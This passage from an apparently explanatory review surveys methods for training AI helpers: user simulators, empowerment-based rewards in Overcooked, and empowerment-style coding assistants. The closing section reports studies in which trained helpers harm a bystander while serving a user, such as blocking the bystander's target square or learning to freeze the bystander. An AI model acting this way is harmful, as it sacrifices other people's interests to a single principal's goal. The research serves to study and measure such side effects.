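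The choice of human model also matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares language models told to role-play a user against models fine-tuned on real users' messages. The fine-tuned models produced better assistants, and making the user models larger helped only if they were fine-tuned. No one seems to have trained an assistant with AssistanceZero's kind of search over whole conversations yet.

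### Rewarding the human's influence instead

A helper could also avoid inferring the goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, reward a helper for increasing the human's "effective empowerment", which measures how much the human's actions affect what happens later:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

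Here $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps in the future, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the human's action reduces uncertainty about that state. Suppose a person turns left or right with equal probability, and each way leads to a different room. Their choice carries one bit of information about where they will end up. If boxes block both ways, it carries none. A helper that moves the boxes earns a reward without knowing which room the person wants.

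Calculating mutual information directly is impractical in large environments, so Myers and colleagues estimate it. They train one network to predict the future from the state and both players' actions, and another to predict it without the human's action. The helper's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which measures how much the human's action mattered. The helper trains by ordinary reinforcement learning while the estimates continue to improve.

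They also proved that, under certain conditions, more empowerment guarantees the human a higher minimum reward, averaged over possible goals. The proof assumes that the human acts roughly rationally and can eventually reach every state, that the helper looks far enough ahead, and that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is far from true when the goals are houses, since almost every arrangement of blocks is a meaningless jumble.

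In Overcooked, Myers and colleagues paired the helper with an imitation-based human model:

| Layout | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment helper beat a random one by 21% to 40%. The reward-inference helper never clearly beat the random one, so the results don't show that empowerment is better than a good method of inferring goals. Myers and colleagues didn't test the helper with people.

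Empowerment removes the penalty for wrong guesses, but it might not cure inaction in Minecraft. The human can already place any block within reach, so a helper that waits takes away little of the human's influence. A helper that finishes a wall saves the human work without necessarily giving them more control, and it might receive less reward than one that stays out of the way. The approach suits tasks where people are stuck better than tasks where they have a lot to do. Myers and colleagues point out that people often want to give up options. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices about holidays, but a helper shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason.

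Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants. They train an assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. To make each training example, they cut a human-written program at a random point and keep the longest continuation whose probability as a whole, according to a language model, stays above a cutoff. If each word has a 95% chance and the cutoff is 50%, the continuation stops after 13 words.

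In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. A helper can therefore be more useful by acting less, if it acts at the right times. The method needs no reward signal, so noisy rewards aren't a problem.

The Minecraft experiments suggest that this may not be enough for building. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a similar autocomplete-style helper, which mostly acted when it was confident about the human's next move. It built 2.3% of the house and saved about five human actions out of 245. Unlike a bad code suggestion, which a programmer can reject with one key, a wrong block stays until someone breaks it. Predicting what the human will do next is also different from working out what would help.

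A helper that empowers one person may also do so at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and a helper that could move boxes. They trained helpers with PPO, either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer and pursue the user's goal. They then measured how often the bystander ended up with less influence than with a helper that acted at random:

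| What the helper can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both kinds of helper often harmed the bystander. In one layout, an empowerment helper that could only push boxes parked itself on the square the bystander was trying to reach. But the goal-inferring helper was much worse than the empowerment helper when it had the most power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal, so the helper learned to freeze the bystander. The empowerment helper had less reason to do this, because its reward calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

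The same incentive could affect a helper trained on a shared reward. That reward counts only what the human and the helper achieve, so keeping the human's part of the reward doesn't protect anyone else. Rewarding the helper equally for empowering the user and the bystander increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original helper had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person.
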